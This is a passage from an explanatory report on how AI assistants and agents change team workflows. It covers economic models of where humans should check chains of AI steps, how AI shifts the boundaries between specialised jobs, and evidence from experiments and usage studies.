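Simulated colleagues also differ from real ones in expertise and availability. All the members ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, so the "specialists" had different instructions but no training or experience that the agent lacked. Such expertise is the main reason for having a lawyer on the team. A simulated colleague also approves an action almost at once, whereas a real lawyer may be unavailable for days. The simulations therefore capture the misunderstandings that extra members cause, but not the full benefit of their expertise or the full delay of waiting for them.

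A small pilot with real people had similar problems. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, gave three teams of four AI researchers at their organisation 100 minutes to produce a research paper, using any of four AI tools. Members often worked in private sessions, as they would with personal assistants. One participant wrote that AI is "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". The AI also produced material faster than the team could check it together. In one team, Claude drafted a summary so full of unexplained acronyms that other members couldn't follow it. Another team stopped using AI to design its experiment after about half an hour.

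Afterwards, all three teams wanted to work through the stages in order instead of in parallel, and participants asked for a way to share their AI sessions. Observers had logged 33 uses of AI, but for 27 of them they recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the output. Members may not have checked some of that output, they may have checked it privately, or a busy observer may have missed the decision.

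Sankaran and Banerjee also gave one of the problems to an autonomous AI system, which wrote a complete draft without help in the remaining time. Nobody scored the draft or the teams' papers, so the pilot doesn't show whether the teams or the lone AI did better work. It involved only 12 participants, all under severe time pressure, and no team worked without AI. The pilot suggests a plausible way that private assistants could leave a team with more material and less shared understanding, but it can't show how often this happens.

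Requiring people to use AI together does not always help. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some pairs had to talk through a problem and then have Microsoft's Copilot draft a document from the transcript, while others used Copilot however they liked. Sankaran and Banerjee report that documents from the first method scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, and that fewer of those pairs produced a document at all. The timing of the sessions, uneven dropout and a grading system sensitive to length could explain some of this. Even so, the results give firms a reason to be cautious about prescribing exactly how their specialists should share an AI.

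### The comparison that is still missing

The people in these experiments had little time to become a team. Most of the pairs at P&G barely knew each other and worked together for a day, and Ju and Aral's pairs had 40 minutes. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied groups of three with one or two AI members, but they only exchanged text messages for ten minutes. More time could change the results in either direction. A lawyer who works with the same agent for a year may learn which of its mistakes to look for, or may get bored and stop looking.

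The AI was also on these teams only briefly. A shared agent's memory should become more useful over months, and an experiment that ends the same afternoon can't test that. The five-month study of Google's Team Agent lasted long enough but did not measure output.

The lone AI appears only in the meta-analysis, which covers experiments on people using AI, and in the simulations, which involve no real people. Neither compares it with an established team that shares an agent.

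A fair trial would randomly assign similar projects to teams with private assistants, teams with a shared agent and an autonomous worker whose result one person checks. It would measure the quality of the result and the hours people spend reading, correcting and waiting. It would also have to use projects as they arise in the firm, because complete briefs would favour the autonomous worker, and hiding a fact like the lawyer's promise to the regulator in every project would put it at an unfair disadvantage.

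Software for part of this trial already exists. Pairit can combine any number of people and AI agents in one live session, although Ju and Aral have so far reported using it only with pairs. Cost is probably the larger obstacle. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that a one-day workshop on the scale of P&G's costs more than a million dollars, and this trial would have to run for months.

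## Hand-offs, checks and the redesign of a workflow

Until someone funds that trial, a team has to decide how closely to check an AI's work by estimating the cost of each check and hand-off. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) offer an economic model that helps with this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They treat production as a fixed series of necessary steps and ask which ones a firm should give to AI to minimize the cost of human time.

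### Manual, augmented and automated steps

The model allows three ways of doing a step:

- A person does a manual step without AI.
- AI does an augmented step, and a person checks the output before the work continues.
- AI does an automated step and passes its output straight to the next AI step. Nobody looks at that output, so the step takes no human time.

AI succeeds at a given step with probability q. The person checks each attempt and asks the AI to try again until one succeeds, which takes 1/q attempts on average. If c is the time needed to write the request and check one attempt, an augmented step takes an average of c/q of human time. For example, if c is six minutes and the AI succeeds half the time, the step takes an average of 12 minutes.

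An AI chain is a run of consecutive steps done by AI in which a person checks only the last output. Automated steps occur only inside these chains. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who decides what question to ask, then has AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report. The data scientist reads the report but not the work behind it, and later presents the findings in person.

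An attempt at a chain succeeds only if AI gets every step right. If failures are independent, the probability of that is the product of the individual probabilities, so a chain of r steps needs 1/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵣ) attempts on average. Each attempt requires one check of the last step, which takes cᵣ:

expected human time = cᵣ / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵣ)

A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it doesn't need more checks per attempt. An extra step is worth adding if the checking it saves outweighs the added risk of failure.

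### Why AI may take over a step that people do better

The paper illustrates this with three steps. The times are in arbitrary units, which can be read as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI, step by itself | Better by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 | Person |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 | Person |
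| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 | AI |

If each step goes to whoever does it better by itself, the total is

25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4

If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the third, it is

4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6

The chain fails about three times in four, so the person makes nearly four checks on average. But these checks are short, and they replace 25 minutes of work on the first step. AI almost never gets that step wrong, but checking it separately takes as long as doing it.

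AI is poor at the second step, and chaining only the second and third would raise the total to 39.8. The second step is in the chain because it lies between the other two. Doing it by hand would break the chain, and someone would then have to do or check the first step separately. Demirer and colleagues chose these numbers to show that such a case can occur, so the example doesn't indicate how common it is.

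### The same four steps in a different order

The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two hard steps and two easier ones. Each hard step takes 6 minutes to do by hand or 3.5 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it 30 per cent of the time. Each easier step takes 8 minutes to do by hand or 6 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it 70 per cent of the time.

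When the two kinds of step alternate, AI saves no time. An easier step would take 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly longer than the 8 minutes it takes by hand, and a chain that included a hard step would take longer still. People therefore do all four steps by hand, which takes 6 + 6 + 8 + 8 = 28 minutes. When the easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both before anyone checks, which takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16. The total falls to about 24.2 minutes, although the steps and the AI are the same.

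A firm can't always choose the order of the steps in a workflow. In the February version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI prepare the background research, examples and slides in one block before the lecture, but a tutor needs similar material at moments that depend on what the student has just said.

In the fitness app launch, the lawyer's work could come earlier. A legal review after the designer has finished the screen interrupts the AI's work between the design and the code. If the lawyer instead settles the rules for route sharing before anyone draws a screen, the AI can produce the screen, the code and a draft announcement in one run. This only works if the lawyer can foresee the problem without seeing a screen.

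Rearranging the work may also matter more as AI improves. The paper traces a two-step workflow, with one step hard for AI and one easy, as a measure of AI quality rises from 0 to 1. Up to 0.5, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm gives AI the easy step, and the time gradually falls to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it has AI do both steps in a chain, and the time drops quickly towards 4 minutes. A firm that kept the old arrangement would miss most of the last improvement.

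### What the model says about hand-offs

In the longer run, the firm in the model can also change who does which steps. Each time work passes to another person, the one handing it over spends time explaining what they did, why, and what state it is in. That time costs more when the person is highly paid. The cost also depends on where the work is split, because a signed-off specification is easier to pass on than half-finished work. Demirer and colleagues use these costs to study which tasks belong in one job.

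They expect AI to make some hand-offs easier by summarising the work or drafting the documentation. A shared agent could do this for the launch team, provided the reasons were in its thread.

The model accounts for the time lost in a hand-off but not for the mistakes it can cause. The lawyer's "default off" email took a few seconds to write, but it was risky because the engineer could misunderstand it. A team that measured only the time its members spend on hand-offs would see almost no problem with this one.

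### The launch as one long chain

Demirer and colleagues' model applies naturally to both shared agents and autonomous workers, though they don't compare the two. An autonomous worker carries out one long chain of steps across roles, and the product manager checks the result at the end. If a specialist checks the work partway through, the chain splits into two shorter ones. With personal assistants, each specialist checks their own part, so no chain extends beyond one role.

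As an invented example, suppose AI has a 70 per cent chance of getting the screen and its sharing rules right, and an 80 per cent chance of getting everything after that right. If the final check takes an hour, the autonomous worker requires 60/(0.7 × 0.8) = 107 minutes of human time on average. If the lawyer also spends 15 minutes checking each version of the screen, the average falls to 15/0.7 + 60/0.8 = 96 minutes, because fewer bad versions reach the hour-long check.

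More generally, let P be the chance that the work before the added check is right, and Q the chance that the work after it is right. The added check saves time if

added check < final check × (1 − P)/Q

In the launch, the limit is 60 × 0.3/0.8 = 22.5 minutes, so a 15-minute check is worthwhile but a 30-minute check is not. An added check is most useful when the early work often fails or when the final check is long. In the paper's three-step example, a check after the second step would take slightly too long, at 3.5 minutes against a limit of 3.2.

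Under the same formula, involving the lawyer is sometimes not worthwhile. If AI gets the screen right 95 per cent of the time, the limit drops to under four minutes. If the lawyer's time costs twice as much as the product manager's, those 15 minutes cost as much as 30 of the product manager's and are no longer worthwhile. The lawyer may also need time to read the thread before making a judgement, and the formula leaves out the hours the AI may spend waiting for a reply.

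However, a check in the model can only accept or reject work, whereas a lawyer can also explain what is wrong. Explaining that routes reveal home addresses should improve the code and the announcement as well as the screen. If this raises the chance of getting the later work right from 80 to 90 per cent, the total falls to 88 minutes, and the lawyer's check is worth doing if it takes no more than 28 minutes. The benefit of a shared layer therefore depends on whether specialists provide information as well as approval.

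### When the assumptions fail

The formula for a chain assumes that failures are independent, which may be too pessimistic within one attempt. A confusing brief might cause mistakes in all four parts of the launch, while a clear one causes none. If each part succeeds 79 per cent of the time, the chance that all four succeed is 39 per cent when failures are independent and 79 per cent when the parts always succeed or fail together.

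The formula gives each new attempt the same chance of success, which can be far too optimistic. An AI that doesn't know about the lawyer's promise to the regulator will probably break it on the fifth attempt too. The formula is too pessimistic for mistakes that the checker can explain, because the next attempt starts with better instructions and the AI may need to redo only one part.

In the model, the check also catches every failure. If the person checking the three-step chain missed one faulty result in five, about 37 per cent of the results they accepted would be wrong, because the chain produces so many faulty ones. If people did the first two steps by hand and AI did only the third, the figure would be about 2 per cent, provided that manual work contains no mistakes, as in the model.

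Careless checking cuts the long chain's expected human time from 15.6 minutes to 9.9, because a person who wrongly accepts a result stops asking for new attempts. A firm that recorded only staff time would see this as an improvement.

Another difficulty with the three-step example is that it assumes a four-minute check of the third step will reveal any mistake in the first, which takes 25 minutes to check separately. This is plausible for some work, because a data scientist may notice an absurd figure in a report and trace it back to bad data. But in the launch, the last output is the campaign, and a well-written announcement doesn't show whether the code exposes anyone's address.

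Finally, a check may take longer when the chain is longer. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out to keep the notation simple. They argue that chaining would still save human time as long as the extra checking takes less time than the added step would by itself. That is a reasonable defence of chains in general, but even a little extra checking can change how long the best chain is.

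In the three-step example, the result is sensitive to small changes in checking time. Adding a check after the second step raises the total from 15.6 minutes to 16.7. But if every unchecked step adds just 0.3 minutes to the check at the end of its chain, the arrangement with two checks has the lower total. The extra time matters because the person spends it again on each attempt, and the full chain takes nearly four attempts.

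In a team of specialists, the final check probably grows by much more than that. Either one person has to understand the design, the code, the law and the marketing, or four people have to look at the result, in which case the firm still pays all four specialists. This suggests that the model favours long chains too much for work that crosses several fields.

### Do AI steps cluster in real work?

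If chains save time, the steps that AI does should tend to be next to each other. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 872 US occupations. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a government database, and used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to identify which ones people were already doing with AI.

O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in a sensible order. In these sequences, runs of consecutive tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. The researchers also compared similar tasks across occupations. With controls for the type of work, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was. Whether tasks two places away were done with AI made no clear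 difference.

The generated order is an obvious weakness. A language model may put similar tasks together because they sound alike, and similar tasks are likely to suit AI equally well. That could create clusters that don't exist in any workplace. The researchers repeated the analysis with ten other prompts and got much the same results. When they tested their method on processes with a known order, it recovered much of that order.

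Their best answer to the problem is a second dataset, a catalogue of 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement and after-sales service, that practitioners had put in order. The catalogue doesn't record AI use, so the researchers matched each activity to the most similar O*NET task. By this rough method, AI did only 4 per cent of the steps. Runs of AI steps averaged only 1.16 steps, but they were again longer than chance would produce.

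The evidence is mixed on whether firms use AI less when the steps that suit it are scattered. Firms did use AI less in business processes where those steps were scattered, even after the researchers accounted for how many steps suited AI. For occupations, the October version of the paper finds no statistically clear effect, although the February version reported one. These results are all associations, and the researchers don't claim that the order of the steps caused the differences.

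Even the clusters may not be chains, because a person could have checked each task in them. The Anthropic data distinguish between assisting with a task and automating it, but those labels don't fit the model's definitions, so the researchers combined them. The average run is only 1.45 tasks long, so most runs must consist of a single task. An O*NET occupation is also one person's job, so this part of the evidence is about AI within a role, not AI that carries work from a designer to a lawyer.

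### An experiment on reorganising startups

If the model is right, firms with the same AI could get very different results depending on how they arrange their work. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested a related idea with 515 young companies in an online startup programme, randomly choosing which founders would learn how other firms had reorganised production around AI.

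All the startups had the same access to AI. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that each received about $25,000 in credits for AI services and three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed in what they studied at a weekly one-hour workshop. One covered standard topics such as identifying customers and testing business ideas, while the other studied companies that had rebuilt their workflows, using diagrams of the work before and after.

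One of these cases was Gamma, which makes presentation software. A product manager there would normally write a specification for a designer, who would pass the design to an engineer, who would pass the code to a tester. Gamma instead used AI to find patterns in how customers used the product and to generate new versions of it. One product manager could then release features that had previously needed a team, but someone had to develop tests of whether the AI's versions were better.

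Another company, FazeShift, automated an eight-step process for collecting payments, in which clerks had been copying information between programs. AI now does the routine work, and people handle the cases it flags. People check only some of the results of this long chain, so the process depends on the AI flagging the cases that need a person.

Founders who studied these cases reported an average of 8.8 uses of AI, compared with 6.1 in the other group. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They also said they needed 39.5 per cent less outside investment, while their demand for labour did not change. Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, notes that the extra tasks were internal, such as building products and making financial models. Meetings with customers and investors did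 not increase.

Because the startups were assigned to groups at random and had the same tools, this is good evidence that what founders learned made a difference. The size of the revenue effect is less certain. The startups with the highest revenue gained the most, so a typical startup should not expect its revenue to nearly double. The experiment lasted about ten weeks, too short to show whether the advantage would persist.

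*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the trial's registration, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months. The researchers planned in advance to measure revenue, but it was one of several secondary measures and deserves more caution than the main ones. According to the registration, the workshops also explicitly encouraged founders to use AI throughout the company, so some of the increase in reported uses may come from that encouragement rather than from knowing how to reorganise.

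Nielsen goes too far in presenting the experiment as a comparison between firms that redesigned whole workflows and firms that only sped up individual tasks. The researchers randomly assigned the workshops, not the way each startup then worked. Some founders in the first group may have changed little, and some in the second may have redesigned a workflow on their own.

The experiment also does not show which arrangement suits a team of specialists. The median startup had four people, and the founders of such a small company can change everyone's work in a week. Some examples favour removing roles. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services startup that replaced a sequence of dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collector with connected AI modules. But the researchers did not compare startups that did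 this with startups that kept the specialists and gave them a shared agent.

### Why individual gains may not reach the firm

Larger companies often report that AI helps their staff without seeing much effect on profit. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, is the August 2026 edition of the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey of companies about AI. In it, 40 per cent of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent the year before. According to Tinkoff's summary of the results, quoted in ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of organisations reported any positive contribution to operating profit.

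Both can be true. In Nielsen's example, a workflow has ten steps of equal length, and AI doubles the speed of one. The person who does that step has good reason to be pleased, but the whole workflow takes only 5 per cent less time. If the next person is already busy, the work may just wait longer for them, as it could with the launch team's four personal assistants.

The survey is weaker evidence for reorganisation than the startup experiment. It relies on what respondents believe about their own productivity and their employer's profits, and many employees can't observe those profits. Profits could also stay flat in a company with well-designed workflows because AI costs money, because competition forces the company to pass some of the savings on to customers, or because new systems take years to pay off. The 37 per cent also includes companies with very small gains, so it can't be compared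 with the startups' 1.9-fold difference in revenue.

ITPro also cites the consulting firm Accenture, which found a similar gap and attributed it partly to companies changing their processes more slowly than they adopt AI. McKinsey and Accenture both sell advice on changing processes, so they have a commercial interest in this explanation. But it is consistent with the experiment, in which firms with the same tools performed differently.

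*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) uses company data to trace productivity gains from AI investment to firm-specific knowledge that employees build up by doing the work. This knowledge is also hard to buy along with the software. In the launch team, it might include knowing which of the agent's mistakes the engineer can catch in a minute and which only the lawyer will notice. A team would need that knowledge to estimate the probabilities in the chain formula and decide where to put its checks.

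Earlier technologies also took time to pay off. Factories gained most from electricity after they replaced one central source of power with many small motors, which let them rearrange the floor and the sequence of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, argues that AI agents may spread new ways of working faster because people can try them without rebuilding a factory. The launch team could try having the lawyer settle the sharing rules first on one feature, and count the corrections and the hours everyone spends. If the results are worse, the team could go back to the old order for the next feature.

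## How AI moves the boundaries between specialised jobs

Changing the order of the work can also change who does each part. Suppose the lawyer on the fitness app team has always written the help page that explains the privacy settings. If the lawyer now settles the rules for route sharing at the start, the marketer could write the page from those rules. Whether the team should move the task depends on why the lawyer was doing it.

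### Why one person does several tasks

In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy recounts the economist Luis Garicano's thought experiment about a historian who is an expert only on 13 May 1775. However much this historian knew about that day, coordinating with the experts on 12 May and 14 May would take more effort than the extra knowledge was worth. This is why real historians cover longer periods and most jobs combine several tasks.

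A task bundle is the set of tasks that make up one job. It is strong if splitting it is costly and weak if not. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, apply this distinction to a job with two tasks. AI can either help with one task while a person still does both, or do that task alone and leave the person with the other.

In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and the job becomes narrower. Employment may not fall straight away, because the service gets cheaper and new customers may create more work on the remaining task. People lose work to AI once lower prices stop attracting enough customers. In a strong bundle, AI improves the person's work but can't take a task out of the job. The person still provides the whole service, which protects the job and the worker's share of the revenue. Therefore, even if AI is equally good at tasks in two occupations, employment might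 fall in only one of them.

Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that splitting a job can make the work worse, because doing one task sometimes improves performance at another. A radiologist who has spoken with the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. Liability also keeps tasks together, because banks, regulators and clients want somebody to answer for the result. An accountant who signs an audit is legally liable for it, even if AI drafted part of it.

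Tasks may also depend on shared context, a condition that a press report on longform.social attributes to the paper. In customer service, for example, a routine call about a bug can turn into a much harder problem with the customer's account, and whoever takes over has to find out what has already happened. Wu spent time with a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating routine work from delicate work would require constant switching between AI and people, which would cost too much to coordinate.

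In the launch, the lawyer's legal research and final approval stay together because the lawyer is liable and would not want to approve a conclusion without knowing how somebody reached it. The help page is less closely tied to the lawyer's other tasks. The marketer could write it well, but would first need to know what the lawyer had decided and why.

Garicano's best example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Online booking took the search for flights and hotels out of the job, and employment fell more than 60 per cent from its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved into planning and personalised trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano attributes the rise to automation removing the weak part of the job and leaving the strong part, but the average would also rise if the lowest-paid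 agents left first.

A more general problem is that a bundle of tasks is easy to call strong after the job has survived. A convincing test would measure how costly a job was to split before AI arrived, then check whether the job changed as predicted.

That cost can also fall. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Garicano gave in July, workers have more to fear from unbundling than from automation itself. If coordination becomes easy enough, AI can take over more of the tasks and leave people with little of their original jobs. Supporters of the shared layer like that each specialist keeps a role, but a shared agent that explains everybody's decisions to everybody else also makes those roles easier to split up.

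### Expensive time against lost context

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model of where one job should end and the next begin. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, released the first version in May. The model ranks tasks by the expertise they require, and the most expert task in a job determines its wage. If a job covers a wide range of tasks, the firm therefore pays an expert's wage for simple work. If the firm splits the tasks among several people, each person who takes over work has to figure out what was done before. Job boundaries settle where these two costs balance.

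AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, merely by reducing the context that people lose when work changes hands. This is the most relevant result for a team with a shared agent.

In an invented example, a lawyer costs $120 an hour and a marketer $60. A launch needs an hour of legal judgment, which only the lawyer can provide, and a help page that either of them could write in an hour. If the lawyer does both, the work costs $240. If the marketer writes the page, they first spend 75 minutes finding out what "default off" means and whom it affects, which brings the total to $255, so the lawyer keeps the task.

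Then the team adopts a shared agent that keeps the lawyer's reasons in a common thread, so the marketer needs only 15 minutes to catch up. The total cost falls to $195 if the marketer writes the page, so the task moves from the lawyer to the marketer. This narrows the lawyer's job and widens the marketer's, even though the agent hasn't written any of the page or given a legal opinion.

More generally, let t be the time the simple task takes, r the time the other person needs to catch up, W the expert's hourly wage and w the other person's. Moving the task saves money if w(t + r) is less than Wt, which means

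r < t × (W/w − 1)

When the expert costs twice as much, as here, the task should move if catching up takes less time than the task itself.

A private assistant can have the opposite effect. Suppose it cuts the writing time from 60 minutes to 20 for whoever uses it, but doesn't help the marketer catch up. The limit on r then drops to 20 minutes, far below the 75 the marketer needs, so the lawyer has even more reason to keep the page.

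| What the AI does | Time to write the page | Time to catch up | Cost if the lawyer does both | Cost if the marketer writes the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | $240 | $255 |
| Preserves context only | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | $240 | $195 |
| Speeds up writing only | 20 minutes | 75 minutes | $160 | $215 |
| Both | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | $160 | $155 |

The example assumes that both people write equally good pages, and it leaves out the price of the AI and the time the lawyer spends explaining. Demirer and colleagues do count explaining time in their model of AI chains. In their model too, shorter tasks make it cheaper to combine jobs, while shorter hand-offs make it cheaper to split them. A shared agent that does the work and preserves the context makes both combining and splitting cheaper. In the last row of the table, the two choices differ by only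 $5.

Near the point where the choice changes, a lot of work can move for very little gain. If the marketer's catch-up time fell from 61 minutes to 59, an hour of writing would move to a different person and the team would save one dollar. Gans derives the more general result that gradual improvements in technology noticeably change what people in a job do, while the savings from redrawing the boundaries are much smaller. So firms that rewrite their job descriptions because of AI have not necessarily become more productive.

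Larger changes occur when the number of jobs changes or when a machine has a standardised interface, which lets someone use it without knowing the history of the work. If a translation program needs only the finished announcement, for example, a firm can separate translation from the rest of the marketer's job. Other machines work well only for someone who knows the context. In Gans's model, automation with these machines can widen a job in the middle of the expertise ranking, because the person who knows the context is also the best person to run the machine.

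Firms may also have to decide how to divide the tasks that remain. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, imagines a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could create one broad role for a doctor who advises colleagues and oversees the AI model, or it could have a senior doctor concentrate on advice and hire a specialist to monitor the model. The same AI can reward either breadth or depth, depending on which roles the hospital creates.

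These choices also affect pay. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who lost similar arithmetic and checking tasks to computers. Wages rose for accounting clerks, whose remaining work required judgment, and fell for inventory clerks, whose remaining work was closer to stacking shelves. This fits Gans's view that pay depends on the most expert task left in a job.

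Gans's model also qualifies the claim that strong bundles protect workers, because protecting a bundle can save the top job while eliminating a less expert one. For example, a firm might keep its lawyers responsible for the whole of every contract review. If AI then does the document search, the lawyers keep their complete jobs, but the paralegals who used to do the search may lose theirs.

### Signs that roles are merging

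Many people in technology expect AI to turn specialists into generalists. At the startup Gamma, for example, one product manager could release features that had previously needed a team. At Procter & Gamble, AI removed the difference between technical and commercial employees' proposals, though only in a one-day workshop.

Anthropic (2025) looked for such changes among its own staff by surveying 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewing 53 of them, and analysing 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Many employees said they were becoming more "full-stack", able to work on every layer of a program, from the database to the user interface. Employees estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

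When people use AI to do work outside their role, specialists in that work can be brought in earlier or left out until it is finished. One engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface with Claude. Designers, who seem to have learned of it after it was built, were surprised and asked, "wait, you did this?" Another employee said that building something, arranging meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but now took a couple of hours with colleagues in the room.

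Employees also relied less on one another. One sent 80 to 90 per cent of their questions to Claude. Another said Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80 per cent, but that the last 20 per cent was crucial. About half reported no change in how their team collaborated.

The study has limits. Responses were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to answer a survey by the company that makes it. Most of the crossing between jobs was from one kind of software work to a neighbouring one. An engineer who builds an unfamiliar interface can still read the code and test the result, but a designer who asks AI for legal advice may be unable to check the answer.

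OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* covers more occupations. In a sample of over 800,000 work messages from US business users of ChatGPT, 61.5 per cent concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8 per cent concerned tasks from the user's own occupation and 16.8 per cent concerned tasks from another occupation. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5 per cent concerned another occupation's tasks. That share was about three-quarters among customer service workers, designers and human resources staff, according to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026).

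These figures show what people ask about, not whether they do another person's job. A designer who asks what a privacy law means may be preparing for a meeting with the lawyer. People also looked up things outside their field before ChatGPT existed, so without an earlier baseline the figures can't show how much AI has changed this behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs* notes that crossing into other roles was more common in small companies, which have fewer specialists. Some of those users may be doing work that no specialist in the company would have done.

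Agents provide slightly better evidence because they produce finished work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, engineering and coding made up over a quarter of what employees in business functions did with its agent Codex. It is unclear how much of that code their companies used.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) analysed job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. It counted a posting as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. These postings requested an average of 3.35 distinct tasks, compared with 3.19 in other postings. They also combined tasks in more unusual ways. In the average AI-related posting, 8.4 per cent of task pairs had appeared together in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other postings.

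Some AI-related postings combined AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Fixed-price budgets for AI-related postings were about 52 per cent higher than for other work in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to be buying larger projects at nearly the same price per hour.

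This is weaker evidence for broader roles than it first appears. The difference in the number of tasks is only about 5 per cent. The most common kind of unusual pair combined an AI task with a traditional one, as one would expect when people start using a new tool in existing work. It is possible that few of these pairs combined two established professions. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, also present the comparison as descriptive. It shows what clients requested, but not whether one person did all of it.

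The same report contains a different sign that roles are merging. Freelance postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of all postings over two years, while writing was one of the most common uses of ChatGPT. Some clients have probably stopped hiring writers and now draft the text themselves. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fitted this pattern, losing market share if ChatGPT use was relatively heavy and gaining it if use was lighter. The other 20 did not, so direct use of AI explains only part of the change.

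### How far AI can take someone outside their field

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the best evidence here on where people succeed at work outside their own specialism. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier inferred each user's occupation from the transcript and rated their expertise in the task. A second classifier judged whether the user achieved what they wanted. For "verified success", Anthropic also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

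In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software professionals. On a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 89 per cent for software occupations and 88 per cent for everyone else.

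Expertise in the task made a much larger difference. Users whom the classifier rated as novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those rated intermediate or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without any code in 19 per cent of sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the others.

Both findings make sense because expertise here means understanding the task at hand, not skill in programming. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert because they tell Claude which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and notice when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. A senior engineer who asks a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner at that task.

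The people in these sessions who succeed at work outside their specialty therefore seem to rely on knowledge of their own field and use AI to write the code. In the launch, the lawyer might use AI to build a small program that checks whether shared routes begin near a runner's home. The lawyer knows what the program has to catch and can try it on a few routes. But a designer who asks the same AI to approve the sharing rules has no such test to reveal an error in the legal reasoning.

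Most of the gain also came between the novice and intermediate levels. If this holds outside coding, the designer may not need a law degree to use AI well on simple legal questions, but will need to know enough law to recognise harder ones. A security engineer in Anthropic's earlier study described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", a danger that only someone with security experience would have seen.

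The study can't establish that expertise caused the better results. Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work, estimated value and subject, but people still chose their own tasks. The classifiers rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Nobody checked whether the code worked in use after the session, which may be when an outsider's mistakes appear.

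### A study of scientific teams

The rival prediction is that AI will make specialists more specialised. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) tests this on 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. The journal requires authors to state who did what, using a standard list of 14 roles such as software, formal analysis and writing the original draft. Scientific teams are a useful comparison for product teams because their members often have different expertise and produce one joint result.

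Bianchini and Coroama expected large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to let each researcher do more alone, so a task would need fewer people. They also expected AI to make it easier to pass work on, because it can explain a colleague's code or summarise the reasons for an analysis. A researcher who used to stay involved in the writing only to explain one result could then leave the writing to someone else.

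The researchers grouped the 14 roles into six broad tasks. They measured the share of a team that took part in each task, the number of tasks each author did, and how much co-authors' tasks overlapped. For any two authors,

overlap = tasks both did / tasks either did

If one worked on ideas, analysis and writing, and the other on analysis, writing and coordination, they shared two of the four tasks, so their overlap was 0.5.

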